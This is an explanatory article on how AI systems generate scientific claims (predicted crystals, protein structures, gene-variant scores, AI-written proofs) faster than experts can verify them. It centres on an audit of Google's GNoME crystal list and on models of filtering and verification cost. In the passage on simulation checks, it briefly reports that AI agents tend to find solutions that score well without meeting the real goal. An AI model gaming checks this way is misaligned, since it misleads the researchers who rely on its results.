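# When AI Generates Scientific Claims Faster Than Experts Can Check Them

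## What does it mean for machine output to outrun expert checking?

AI systems now propose crystals, protein structures, interpretations of genetic mutations and mathematical proofs in far larger numbers than specialists can examine one at a time. In materials science, for example, researchers at Google described GNoME in November 2023, a system that combines machine learning with quantum-mechanical calculation, and released a list of 384,870 inorganic crystals predicted to be stable. Five months later, two experimental chemists, Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), published an audit of the list, *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, for which they drew ten entries at random.

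The two chemists found a known structure behind each of ten entries, about one in 38,000, and said that making the same comparison by hand for the whole list would be impractical. In *Science’s biggest AI challenge isn’t discovery*, Cory-Wright makes the general point that once machines produce explanations faster than researchers can test them, the bottleneck moves from having ideas to verifying and filtering them.

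Experts fell behind on checking even before AI. The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* describes how Thomas Hales proved the Kepler conjecture (on the tightest way to pack spheres) with hundreds of pages of reasoning and a large body of computer calculation. After years of review, the referees at *Annals of Mathematics* could not certify the proof as a whole. They were checking one proof by one mathematician, but AI systems can now give referees many such proofs in a single release.

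### Candidates, claims and checks

A candidate is a machine-generated item that nobody has checked yet, such as a crystal or a proof. A claim is what somebody asserts about a candidate, and one candidate can carry several claims of different strength. For example, the claim that a crystal has a low calculated energy is much weaker than the claim that a chemist could make it, and the claim that it would work in a battery is stronger still.

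Verification means finding out whether a candidate is what someone claims it is, by experiment, expert reading, calculation or formal proof. The right method depends on the claim and the field. A calculation can settle the claim about energy without settling the one about batteries. Cory-Wright observes that physicists often rely on mathematical consistency and repeatable experiments, while medicine may need clinical trials.

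In an expert audit, specialists examine a small part of a list that is too long to verify in full and use the result to judge the rest. Auditors most want to learn the base rate, the share of valid candidates in the list before any filtering. If the base rate is *p*, someone who tests candidates at random needs 1/*p* tests on average to find a valid one. That means two tests at a base rate of 50% and a hundred at 1%.

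How far a filter can be trusted also depends on the base rate. If 10 of 1,000 candidates are valid, a filter that wrongly rejects 10% of valid candidates and correctly rejects 95% of invalid ones will pass 9 valid candidates and about 50 invalid ones, so roughly 85% of the shortlist is wrong. If 500 of the 1,000 were valid, the same filter would pass 450 valid candidates and 25 invalid ones. The base rate of a new machine-generated list is usually unknown, so a filter's good score on another list is weak evidence that its shortlist will be reliable.

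### What the tests measure

A crystal is a solid in which one small arrangement of atoms, the unit cell, repeats in every direction. Chemists describe a crystal's structure by its symmetry, the size and shape of its unit cell, and the position of each atom in the cell. Many compounds share a structure, so a new compound may be a new combination of elements in a familiar arrangement or, much more rarely, a new arrangement.

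Density functional theory, or DFT, is the standard quantum-mechanical method for calculating a crystal's energy. To judge stability, researchers compare that energy with the energy of other materials the same atoms could form. Suppose elements A and B, whose energies are set to zero in their pure forms, make a known compound AB at −1.0 electronvolt per atom, and a program proposes AB₃. The same atoms could instead form AB plus leftover B, a mixture that averages −0.5 electronvolt per atom. AB₃ should therefore be stable if its calculated energy is −0.6, but should decompose into AB and B if it is −0.4. The lowest available energies across all compositions form a boundary called the convex hull, and a candidate on or near it is considered computationally stable.

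This gives a chemist less information than the word "stable" suggests. It doesn't include a recipe for making the compound, and the usual calculation treats a small, perfectly ordered cell at absolute zero, while chemists make most inorganic compounds in hot furnaces. Stability at temperature *T* depends on the free energy, roughly *E* − *TS*, where *E* is the energy and *S* is the entropy, a measure of how many ways the atoms can arrange themselves. The *TS* term vanishes at absolute zero, but in a furnace it favours disorder, so two similar elements tend to scatter at random over the same positions instead of occupying separate ones.

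Chemists commonly use powder X-ray diffraction to find out what a furnace produced. They shine X-rays of a known wavelength λ on the powder and record the angles θ at which strong reflections appear as peaks. Each angle gives a spacing *d* between layers of atoms, through the relation λ = 2*d* sin θ. The positions of the peaks reveal the size and shape of the unit cell, and their heights help show which atoms sit where. The chemist then compares the pattern with those of known compounds and with the one calculated for the candidate. Neighbouring elements in the periodic table scatter X-rays almost alike, so a pattern can fit a proposed crystal without showing whether two such elements occupy separate positions or share them. Robots can do some of this work. Helix (2026) describes the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, where a robot arm weighs, mixes and heats the ingredients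 and the laboratory characterises the product automatically.

In mathematics, a program called a proof assistant can check a proof written as computer code. Lean is the proof assistant that comes up most in current disputes. A formalised proof makes every step explicit, and a small core program, the kernel, accepts the proof only if each step follows by the rules of logic. Lean has had bugs, but Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and that a bug in one is unlikely to turn up in another.

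A proof that passes a software check has been verified only in a narrow sense. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard has listed for any such proof: does the formal statement match the informal one, does the code compile, does it prove that statement, and does it rely on a bug in the kernel? Software can do most of the checking for the last three, but not for the first. Leo de Moura, who developed Lean, told a Stanford meeting that checking statements and definitions is "still going to be a human activity", according to The Stanford Daily's *Stanford symposium brings together Fields medalists and AI researchers* (2026).

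Code that passes Lean's check also doesn't guarantee that the accompanying paper is correct. In October 2026, a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge showed that the Lean proof OpenAI had released for the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, did not match the written proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, but by a different argument from the one in the paper.

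### How large the lists are

Besides GNoME's crystals, three collections recur in these disputes. AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's folded shape from its sequence of amino acids. AlphaMissense, also from Google DeepMind, scores how likely missense variants are to cause disease. These variants are single-letter changes in DNA that swap one amino acid for another. The third is a set of 722 mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026, written by an unreleased model. Mehta's *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* gives the number as 719.

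| Kind of candidate | Number generated | Usual way of checking one item |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted crystals (GNoME) | 384,870 listed as stable | Make the compound, then compare its X-ray diffraction pattern with the predicted one |
| Predicted protein structures (AlphaFold) | More than 200 million | Determine the structure by X-ray crystallography, cryo-electron microscopy or nuclear magnetic resonance |
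| Classified gene variants (AlphaMissense) | About 71 million scored, 89% of them classified as likely harmful or likely benign | Weigh evidence from patients and families, and test the altered protein in the laboratory |
| AI-written mathematical manuscripts (OpenAI) | 722 | Have a specialist read the proof, or formalise it and run a proof assistant |

A few hundred hard claims can take experts about as long to check as a few hundred thousand easier ones. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem ran to 129 pages and took months to verify, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*. If each of the 722 manuscripts took a referee three months, checking them all would take about 180 years of work. If a chemist spent one hour on each GNoME crystal, at 1,800 working hours a year, the total would be about 214 years. These figures are illustrations, not estimates of the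 actual workload, because most of the manuscripts surely need less time than Wiles's proof did, and an hour at a desk isn't enough to verify a crystal.

### False, trivial and unabsorbed claims

People who complain that AI is flooding science may mean any of three things, and a remedy for one may not help with the others.

The most basic complaint is that many of the claims are false. For example, the crystal will not form, the variant is harmless, or the proof has a gap. Readers used to get some warning of such errors from how the work was written. Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, points out in Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'* that terrible mathematicians used to be terrible mathematical writers too, and stressed the wrong things. He says AI has broken that signal because its proofs look convincing whether or not they are right.

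A claim can also be true but trivial. A predicted material may pass every test and still add almost nothing, because anyone in the field could have proposed it by swapping one element for its neighbour in the periodic table. Cheetham and Seshadri ask that a predicted material be credible (someone could make it), novel (more than a trivial extension of known compounds) and of some evident use. They found the overall compositions of GNoME's predicted materials credible, but their main disappointment was with the materials' novelty and usefulness.

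Whether a claim counts as false or trivial can depend on how the reader words it, even when everyone agrees on the facts. One GNoME entry, TbSmSeO₂, places terbium and samarium on separate positions in the crystal. The two ions have the same charge and nearly the same size, so the chemists judged that they would almost certainly mix at random. If the claim is that a crystal with that exact order exists, it is probably false. If the claim is only that some compound contains those elements in those proportions, it is probably true but trivial, because the compound would be a close relative of a lanthanum compound that chemists have known for decades.

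Which kind of checking takes more work is debatable. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (Ma, 2026) argues that validity often takes the most work to check in a scientific paper, since a reviewer can form a first opinion of novelty and significance from an abstract and a figure. That seems right for papers, but it fits crystals less well. A crystal entry is a formula and a set of coordinates, with no abstract to skim, and much of the work in the GNoME audit went into recognising old structures under unfamiliar descriptions.

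A claim can also be unabsorbed, meaning that it is true, important and checked, but no one has had time to understand it. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers, which he had found with the company's model Claude. He published it as about 17 million lines of Lean code, without a conventional paper. A day later the volunteers and organisations behind Lean and Mathlib, its shared library of formalised mathematics, declared "full confidence" in the proof, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). But independent researchers expect that understanding the argument may take years, according to Celik and Al-Hashimi's *The Socratic PAUSE* (2026).

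Some of that bulk is padding. Alpöge himself wrote that the code is "full of garbage obviously, but compiles" (quoted in Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*). *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* (Datta, 2026) reports that one team has cut the proof to some 76,000 lines. If that single newspaper report is right, the proof has shrunk more than 200-fold, but it is still very long and in a language that few number theorists use.

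A machine-checked theorem that mathematicians don't yet understand does less harm than a false one. They can safely build on it because the proof assistant's kernel has checked every step. But they can't yet explain why it is true or which of its ideas would work elsewhere, and for many of them that understanding is the main purpose of a proof.

### What would count as the gap closing

According to Ma, a field's filters keep working only if the resources needed to check one item (*c*), multiplied by the number of items (*N*), stay within the community's total resources for checking (*K*), or *c* × *N* ≤ *K*. If they don't, the field can reduce the resources each check takes, find more people to check, or let fewer items through to the resource-intensive stage. Triage means choosing which candidates get scarce tests or expert time, and in what order.

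Mathematicians have made the most progress in reducing the effort that checking takes. Anthropic says that Claude, working largely on its own, formalised a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. This is the company's account of its own product, but outsiders can rerun the check on a Lean proof. Finding more checkers will be harder. Physics World reports that too few people have the skills to check AI-written proofs as fast as they now appear.

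The condition asks too much if *N* counts everything a machine has ever listed. Nobody needs all 384,870 crystals, and an entry that no one uses misleads no one. A better quantity to track is what Celik and Al-Hashimi call verification debt, the checking that AI contributions still need before anyone can rely on them. It builds up when researchers use these contributions in later claims or decisions without adequate scrutiny. For false claims, then, the gap closes when that debt stops growing. People would check a candidate before building on it or, when using a list in bulk, would know its base rate well enough to say how much error they were accepting.

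Before announcement, trivial claims need only a reliable, automatic comparison with what the field already knows. Cheetham and Seshadri ask for this check and note that crystallographers already have several of the tools for it.

No software can certify that people understand a result. In The Stanford Daily, Tao proposed measuring this by "whether someone can give a talk about it and take questions". The proof of the Riemann hypothesis passed its formal checks within a day of release. But in December 2026, the Oxford mathematician James Maynard noted that no human fully understood it yet, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

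## Why does a claim cost less to generate than to check?

An AI system that proposes crystals or writes papers is a program, so its owner can double the output by running a second copy. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that The AI Scientist wrote complete research papers for roughly $15 each, and that FARS wrote 100 papers in 228 hours, or nine and a half days. A referee who spent one working day on each of those 100 papers would need about five months to read them all.

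Checking takes trained people, and in most sciences it also takes materials and equipment. According to *Scaling Science* (2026), laboratories are held back because experiments use up samples, instruments can make only so many measurements, and reactions and cultures need time. In *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026), who all work at Google DeepMind, which built GNoME, expect the cost of producing a hypothesis to approach zero while the cost of physically testing it stays much the same, unless someone invests heavily in laboratories. Without that investment, they write, automating ideas will just move the backlog to the laboratory.

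Making generation cheaper barely helps when checking costs far more. Suppose a team checks everything it generates, and each candidate costs $1 to generate and $99 to check. A budget of $1 million then covers 10,000 candidates. If generation became free, the same budget would cover only about 101 more. *NOVA* (Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard, 2026), a mathematical model of AI-driven discovery, gives the general rule that a budget *B* covers *B*/(*c* + *τ*) candidates, where *c* is the cost of generating one and *τ* the cost of checking it.

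The A-Lab shows how large the gap can be. In its first reported run, the robot laboratory attempted 58 target compounds in 17 days. At that pace, attempting GNoME's 384,870 crystals would take 384,870 × 17/58 ≈ 112,800 days, or about 309 years. Funding 309 such laboratories could cut this to a year. But the calculation assumes that every crystal is as easy to attempt as those 58, and an attempt isn't a verified result. Other chemists later disputed the new materials that the A-Lab team reported from that run.

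### How many reviews does one valid result take?

In practice, people put a cheap filter in front of the experts. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, give a formula for how much expert work is left. Take *N* candidates with a base rate *p*, so that *pN* are valid and (1 − *p*)*N* are not. The filter has an invalid-rejection rate *R*, the share of invalid candidates that it correctly discards, and a false-rejection rate *F*, the share of valid ones that it wrongly discards. It therefore passes *p*(1 − *F*)*N* valid candidates and (1 − *p*)(1 − *R*)*N* invalid ones. If experts review everything that passes, dividing the total by the number of valid candidates gives

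reviews per valid result = 1 + (1 − *p*)(1 − *R*) / (*p*(1 − *F*)).

With a base rate of 1% and no filter, *R* and *F* are both zero, and the formula gives 1 + 0.99/0.01 = 100 reviews. A filter with *R* = 90% and *F* = 5% reduces this to 1 + 0.099/0.0095, or about 11. If each review were an attempt at the A-Lab's pace, and every attempt gave a clear answer, the filter would increase the yield from one valid material a month to one every three days or so.

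| Base rate | No filter | *R* = 90%, *F* = 5% | *R* = 99%, *F* = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| 1% | 100 | 11 | 2.0 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 106 | 12 |

When valid candidates are rare, the workload depends mostly on how many invalid ones reach reviewers. Raising *R* from 90% to 99% eliminates nine tenths of the wasted reviews.

The formula counts only the valid results that survive the filter, so a bad filter can look good. At a base rate of 1%, a filter with *R* = 99.9% and *F* = 90% also leaves about two reviews per valid result, but it rejects nine out of ten valid results. Accuracy can mislead too, because a filter that rejected everything would be right 99% of the time at this base rate. Nie and colleagues therefore set a limit on *F* and look for the filter with the highest *R* within it. They also assume that the experts are always right, and they leave out the resources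 needed to run the filter.

### Three regimes of checking

How good a filter can be depends on what sort of check the claim allows. Avestimehr and colleagues illustrate their model with three cases.

The first is formalised proof, where checking with a proof assistant is close to perfect. *R* is 100% and *F* is zero, though only for the claim as formally stated.

Proposed molecules and materials belong to a second regime, in which researchers check candidates by experiment or simulation. The results are noisy, so some valid candidates fail and some invalid ones pass. Simulations are usually cheaper than experiments, but Tomašev and colleagues warn that simulations are often crude approximations, and that AI agents are particularly good at finding solutions that score well without meeting the real goal. They recommend using simulations to filter candidates but not to replace experiments.

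The third regime covers hypotheses that nobody can test yet, because the experiment would take years or need instruments that don't exist. In the extreme case, Avestimehr and colleagues consider discovery by AI alone essentially impossible, since even a true hypothesis would not pass any check, and they think human expertise is indispensable there.

Claims about the same crystal can require different kinds of checks. For example, testing whether it can be made takes experiments with noisy results, while testing whether batteries containing it will last 20 years may take 20 years of use.

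### How accepted errors can spread

Imperfect checks do more damage when a system learns from its own results. Avestimehr and colleagues model a loop in which an AI system generates candidates, a checker accepts some of them, and developers retrain the system on an archive of the accepted ones. The system makes the easy discoveries first. Later, more and more of its valid output repeats what is already in the archive, so new valid candidates become rare while invalid ones may stay as common as before.

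Let *M* be the share of the output that is both valid and new, and *U* the share that is invalid. The checker then accepts about (1 − *R*)*U* / ((1 − *F*)*M*) invalid candidates for each new valid one it accepts. This is the fraction from the review formula, except that *M* leaves out valid candidates the system has already found.

Suppose that a checker rejects 99% of invalid candidates (*R*) and 5% of valid ones (*F*), and that half of the output is invalid. Early on, when 20% of the output is new and valid, about 3% of the new entries in the archive are false. Once only 0.1% of the output is new and valid, about 84% of the new entries are false, even though the checker is the same. To keep that share at 10%, the checker could accept only about one invalid candidate in 4,700, instead of one in 100. The check therefore has to become stricter as discoveries become harder to find, which Avestimehr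 and colleagues call the contamination trap.

Retraining can then make the problem worse. If developers reward the system for producing output that resembles its archive, it becomes more likely to repeat entries, whether true or false, and to produce similar claims. Developers can limit this drift by tying each new version to a fixed base model, but that doesn't remove the false entries. The argument rests on a simplified model that leaves out correlated errors and the details of how neural networks learn, so it shows how contamination can happen but not how often it does.

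### Is checking easier than finding?

Many people in AI assume that checking an answer is easier than finding one. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* notes that a sudoku takes many tries to solve but is trivial to check, and that a site like Instagram takes engineers years to build, though anyone can quickly see whether it works. *The Future of Facts* (2026) traces the idea to the distinction in psychology between recognising something and recalling it, and to the P versus NP problem in computer science. P is the class of problems a computer can solve quickly, and NP is the class whose solutions it can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP have no quick solution, but nobody has proved it.

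This idea is compatible with the cost gap, because checking a candidate can cost far less than finding a valid one and still cost far more than generating one. At the earlier prices, generating a candidate costs $1 and checking it costs $99. If 1% of candidates are valid, the team must generate and check 100 on average to find a valid one, which costs $10,000.

*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) explains when checking an answer can be harder than finding one. If a question has exactly one right answer, anyone who can find it can also check a proposed answer by comparing the two. Someone who can only check answers may have to try an enormous number of possibilities to find the right one. If many answers are right, finding one gets easier, but checking an arbitrary answer may not. For example, anyone can write a computer program that eventually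 stops, but Alan Turing proved that no general method can decide whether any given program will. Having many right answers doesn't always make checking hard, since there are infinitely many odd numbers and the last digit is enough to check each one.

A checker can sometimes avoid the hard cases by rejecting any candidate that doesn't come with an easy way to check it. Lean, for example, rejects a proof with a missing step even if the theorem is true. This makes *R* very high, but researchers lose sound ideas that nobody has written out in full.

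Tests on language models partly support the idea that checking an answer is easier than producing one. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models graded the steps of their own solutions to difficult mathematics problems. Each model consistently graded a larger share of steps correctly than it had solved correctly. This is weak evidence, because a model that approved every step would score the same at grading as at solving. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025) measures work by how often models used tools such as web search. It reports that most research questions took less work to check than to answer, with a wider gap on harder questions. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* uses a stricter test, in which a model had to accept the right option and reject every wrong one, and finds that checking was almost as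 hard as answering.

All of these tests use questions with known answers. Claims about new science are harder to check, for reasons that differ with the claim.

A program needs only one combination of elements and positions to propose a new crystal, but someone must rule out every known compound to confirm that the crystal is new. Hypotheses are even harder to check. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) points out that nobody can check whether a hypothesis is true when a system proposes it, so people or language models rate its novelty and plausibility instead. An idea they rate as novel can still turn out to be old or false.

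To confirm that a compound can be made, a chemist has to make it and identify the product. This requires finding the right ingredients, temperature and heating time, which may be harder than the search that produced the candidate compound. A failed attempt doesn't refute the claim, because another recipe might work.

A result's significance depends on what people later do with it. According to Tomašev and colleagues, a proposed drug molecule may be the start of a decade of staged testing, and the trials need human volunteers, who are in limited supply. As Ma says, reviewers can often form a quick first opinion of a paper's novelty and significance, but that doesn't verify either one.

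### Will better models close the gap?

Ma argues that the problem is the effort needed to generate a claim relative to the effort needed to check it, and that better models alone won't solve it. When a plausible paper took months of skilled work to write, that effort kept out much unreliable work, and peer review depended on this. AI has greatly reduced the effort of writing a paper, but it hasn't reduced the effort of checking one as much.

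Ma gives two reasons why progress in AI won't restore the balance between generating claims and checking them. People who profit from volume, such as paper mills that sell fake research, can keep using cheap, unreliable models however good the best ones become. A better generator also lets one person produce many more papers at little extra cost, while someone has to apply a better checker to each paper separately. Ma proposes that authors publish a map of their claims, evidence and assumptions beside the paper, so that each reader doesn't have to reconstruct the argument. Ma acknowledges that this proposal still needs full testing.

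*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) makes a similar argument about the economy as a whole. It predicts that computing power will keep lowering the cost of automating a task, while human time limits how much anyone can check. It also argues that using AI systems to check other AI systems can create false confidence if both miss the same errors, and that automating junior work leaves fewer people who learn to check. These predictions come from a theoretical model, not measurements.

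The strongest reply is that software can also do the checking, and it can be copied as easily as a generator. A proof assistant needs a separate run for each formalised proof, but a thousand runs can happen at once. *Self-verifiable LLM-driven science and why it needs human researchers* (2026) proposes extending this to other sciences by having an AI system list a researcher's unstated assumptions, the researcher approve or reject each one, and software check everything else. In *LLM verification*, Cunningham (2025) predicts that documents of all kinds will come with a checklist of properties that language models have verified. Physical tests can also get cheaper. Tomašev and colleagues note that the cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen by several orders of magnitude.

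On this view, the ratio matters less than Ma suggests, because readers only need a filter good enough for their own purposes. With a filter at *R* = 99.9% and *F* = 5%, experts would need only about two reviews per valid result, even if one candidate in a thousand were valid. A paper mill could send such a filter a large number of papers without adding much to the experts' work.

The reply works well for claims that a computation can settle, and Ma's second reason looks weak for those claims. It works less well where the rules are unwritten. *Self-verifiable LLM-driven science and why it needs human researchers* concedes that scientists often leave significance thresholds, definitions and sampling assumptions implicit, and that a checker can't detect violations of rules it doesn't have.

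The argument is weakest for physical claims. Developers would struggle even to measure *R* for a filter that predicts whether chemists can make a compound, because a failed attempt doesn't prove that the compound is impossible to make. Physical tests also don't always get cheaper, as genome sequencing did. Tomašev and colleagues report that the inflation-adjusted cost of developing an approved drug has roughly doubled every nine years, despite advances in computational drug design, and that clinical trials are a major cause.

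## How did two chemists assess a list of 384,870 predicted crystals?

Cheetham and Seshadri read entries in GNoME's list, compared them with known compounds and counted features across all of it. They did not make any of the crystals. Much of what they objected to results from how GNoME built the list.

### How GNoME built the list

Merchant, Batzner and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*, started from the crystals that two public databases, the Materials Project and the Open Quantum Materials Database, held in 2021. A program swapped some of the elements in these crystals for others. Simple substitution replaces every atom of an element, but GNoME could also replace only some of them, so a crystal with one metal on a set of positions could become one with two metals on separate positions. These swaps gave more than a billion candidates. The team also ran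 a search that started from chemical formulas alone. If a neural network rated a formula as promising, a program tried 100 random arrangements of its atoms.

Neural networks estimated the candidates' energies, and the team ran DFT calculations on the most promising ones. The team then trained the next set of networks on the results and made more swaps in the new stable crystals to generate further candidates. Over six rounds, the share of DFT calculations that confirmed a crystal as stable rose from less than 6% to more than 80%. For searches that began with a formula alone, it rose from less than 3% to 33%. These rates measure how often DFT confirmed the networks' predictions, not whether a chemist could make the crystals.

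The search found 2.2 million structures below the convex hull of earlier work. New crystals can also decompose into other new crystals, so when the team redrew the hull with all of them included, only 381,000 were on it. Earlier work had produced about 48,000 stable crystals by the team's count, which is why the paper claims an "order-of-magnitude expansion in stable materials known to humanity". Merchant and Cubuk (2023) rounded the number to 380,000 in the company's announcement, *Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning*. The released list is slightly longer.

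For experimental support, Merchant and colleagues searched the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), a large collection of structures from experiments, and found that other researchers had independently made 736 of GNoME's stable crystals. GNoME's database also contained 2,202 of the 3,182 compositions that the Materials Project had added since GNoME's starting date, and the structures agreed in 91% of those cases. But the Materials Project also lists calculated crystals that nobody has made, so this second check is only partly a comparison with experiment.

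The 736 matches are good evidence that GNoME can find real compounds. They are about 0.2% of the list, though, and are little help in estimating what share of it is real. Chemists made those compounds for their own reasons, so the lack of a match doesn't mean they tried to make a crystal and failed. The paper also names some open problems, including configurational entropy (the tendency of atoms to mix) and whether anyone can make the crystals.

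### The first 250 entries

GNoME's developers placed 2,047 of the crystals in a searchable archive called GNoME Explorer. Cheetham and Seshadri read the first 250 entries, looking for obvious signs that the crystals were not new. They describe this reading as selective. It can show what kinds of problems the archive contains, but not how common each one is.

Many entries were known compounds listed under unfamiliar formulas. In the table below, Ln stands for any of the lanthanides, a family of metals so similar that chemists expect them to mix freely.

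| GNoME entry | How the chemists read it | Known relative |
|---|---|---|
| Ac(ErB₈)₃ | AcEr₃(B₆)₄, a hexaboride | LaB₆ |
| TbHo₂Tm₉Co₄ | Ln₁₂Co₄, or Ln₃Co | Ho₃Co |
| Tb₁₆Ho(ErIr₄)₃ | Ln₂₀Ir₁₂, or Ln₅Ir₃ | Tb₅Ir₃ |
| K₃Nd(AsO₄)₂ | An arsenate with a phosphate twin | K₃Nd(PO₄)₂ |

A few entries looked impossible rather than unoriginal. TbSmF₃₀ breaks the usual rules of valence, which govern how many bonds an atom forms. Its predicted structure contains fluorine molecules between the metal atoms. The chemists knew of no fluoride like it and suspected that the energy calculations work poorly for elements that are normally gases.

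The chemists' random sample contained ten crystals, which they assessed on paper, but their introduction and some news coverage made this unclear. The introduction refers to a "small, randomized subset" of both the archive and the full list, which is misleading because the 250 crystals from the archive were its first entries, as Silicon Republic correctly reported. 404 Media's *Is Google's AI Actually Discovering 'Millions of New Materials?'* reported that the chemists had taken a random sample of the 380,000 structures and that none passed their test of credibility, novelty and usefulness, but it didn't give the size of the sample.

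### From a few entries to the whole list

Once Cheetham and Seshadri noticed something odd in a few entries, they could use a computer to count how often it occurred in the whole list. For example, they noticed compounds of actinium, a radioactive metal so rare that a ton of uranium yields less than a milligram of it. The archive has 27 actinium compounds, and the full list has about 6,754. Adding compounds of promethium and protactinium, which are similarly scarce, brings the total to 18,138. A further 23,529 entries contain technetium, neptunium or plutonium, which are also highly radioactive.

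Together these make up 41,667 entries, or 10.8% of the list. This is the most reliable number in the audit because it involves no sampling and anyone can reproduce it by searching the formulas. It is relevant to the compounds' usefulness but not to whether they could exist.

The chemists also noticed that many entries had less symmetry than their known relatives. Suppose a mirror plane relates two positions in a crystal. If terbium and samarium mix at random over both positions, the mirror symmetry survives on average, but it is lost if each element takes its own position. A program that keeps separating similar elements should therefore produce too many low-symmetry crystals.

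The counts fit this explanation. The four most common space groups in GNoME's list cover about a third of the entries, and all four lack a centre of symmetry. Among the 24 most common groups in the ICSD, only one lacks a centre, and it accounts for 1% of structures. The two most common groups in the ICSD account for about 8% of its structures each, but only 1.56% and 0.7% of GNoME's list.

The space groups are less direct evidence than the count of radioactive elements. An unusual space group doesn't prove that an entry is wrong, and the ICSD isn't a neutral standard, because it contains crystals that chemists chose to make and whose structures they managed to solve. But partial substitution, a step in GNoME's method that can put two similar metals on separate positions, is a likely cause of the unusual space groups. Merchant and colleagues traced 232,477 of the 381,000 stable structures,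 or 61%, to this step.

### Ten random entries

Cheetham and Seshadri found known structures in the ICSD for their ten random entries, and these usually had higher symmetry than GNoME's versions. One of the ten entries was Hf₄Ir₈N₄NbZr₁₁, a compound of hafnium, iridium, nitrogen, niobium and zirconium.

The compound counts as new under GNoME's substitution step, which accepted only formulas missing from the two starting databases. A chemist starts from the elements instead. Hafnium and zirconium are two of the most similar elements in the periodic table and would almost certainly share positions in the crystal, so their 4 and 11 atoms count as 15 of one kind. In a compound with this much metal, the one niobium atom would probably mix with them too, making 16. Writing M for the mixed metal gives M₁₆Ir₈N₄, or M₄Ir₂N. A search of the ICSD for zirconium, iridium and nitrogen finds Zr₄Ir₂N, which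 has the same ratio and was reported in a 1967 paper.

GNoME's unit cell is a slightly distorted version of the known compound's, although the two look different. The known compound has a cubic cell with four times the volume of GNoME's, which is a slanted box with angles of about 59.7°. A slanted box with equal sides and angles of exactly 60° also describes a face-centred cubic crystal, and has a quarter of the cube's volume.

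A rough calculation shows why the metals should mix. If they scatter at random over the 16 positions, the fractions *x* are 4/16 hafnium, 1/16 niobium and 11/16 zirconium. The entropy per position is −*k* Σ *x* ln *x* ≈ 0.78*k*, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant. At 1,500 kelvin, a plausible furnace temperature, the *TS* term, which the standard calculation leaves out, lowers the free energy by about 0.10 electronvolt per position. Spread over all 28 atoms in the formula, that is 0.057 electronvolt per atom. The ordered crystal would need an energy advantage larger than this to stay ordered, which is unlikely for such similar metals.

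The other entries required different kinds of knowledge. To match Ac₄P₈S₂₈Tl₈ to its known relative, La₂P₄S₁₄Rb₄, the chemists had to know that actinium behaves like lanthanum and that thallium can replace rubidium. Only Ga₂Nb₂₀Os₈ had the same space group as its known relative. That relative belongs to a well-known family of alloys called sigma phases, and the chemists were impressed that GNoME could identify new compositions in the family.

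A predicted crystal that matches a known structure could still exist, but its arrangement of atoms isn't original. Ten entries are too few to say with much certainty how often such matches occur across the list.

### What the critics granted and how DeepMind replied

Cheetham and Seshadri weren't surprised that so many entries had known structures. They thought the underlying approach was sound and expected the list to contain some strikingly novel compounds, although they hadn't found any yet. They also welcomed having more candidates, because they believed most breakthroughs in materials have come from exploring compounds that chemists already know.

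The chemists conceded less about whether the crystals would be useful. Merchant and colleagues had identified 528 promising lithium-ion conductors, which might be used in solid-state batteries. The chemists called these encouraging, but objected that they rely on ions such as telluride and iodide, which let lithium move easily but tend to break down at the voltages a battery needs.

Google DeepMind told 404 Media that it stood by all the claims in the paper. It said that scientists around the world had already made hundreds of the predicted materials, and that it had deliberately put different elements into known structures. That last point is a fair answer to the complaint about familiar structures, if "new" means a new composition. It doesn't answer the complaint about ordering, because the predicted crystal doesn't form if hafnium and zirconium mix.

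In their paper, Merchant and colleagues used matching software to count more than 45,500 new structural prototypes, compared with 8,000 in the Materials Project. Cheetham and Seshadri expected few new structure types. Both could be right about the same entries, because software that treats each ordering of similar metals as a separate prototype will count many where a chemist sees one disordered structure. Neither side has published a count showing how much of the difference this explains.

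### Later re-analyses

The question was still open in 2025, when *Nature* ran a feature headlined "AI is dreaming up millions of new materials. Are they any good?" Researchers have since used computers to examine much larger parts of the list.

The calculated energy is the easiest thing to recheck. Merchant and colleagues had recalculated part of the list with r²SCAN, a slower but more accurate version of DFT, and reported that 84% of crystals with two or three elements stayed stable, as did 86.8% of the four-element crystals tested. In the single-author preprint *Chemistry-resolved disagreement between Materials Project-compatible PBE(+U) and r2SCAN stability verdicts*, Aduru (2026) broke these results down by chemistry for the 139,541 crystals with published recalculations. Overall, 13.0% were no longer stable. Among crystals with four elements, the share ranged from 4.0% for certain alloys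 to 30.7% for certain metal oxides. The share for crystals containing iron was 42.8%.

Aduru stresses that these figures measure disagreement between two methods, not error. GNoME's developers also chose which crystals to recalculate and did not explain their selection. The share of crystals that lost their status also depends on which competing crystals they are compared with, rising from 13.0% to 25.8% when the widest set is used.

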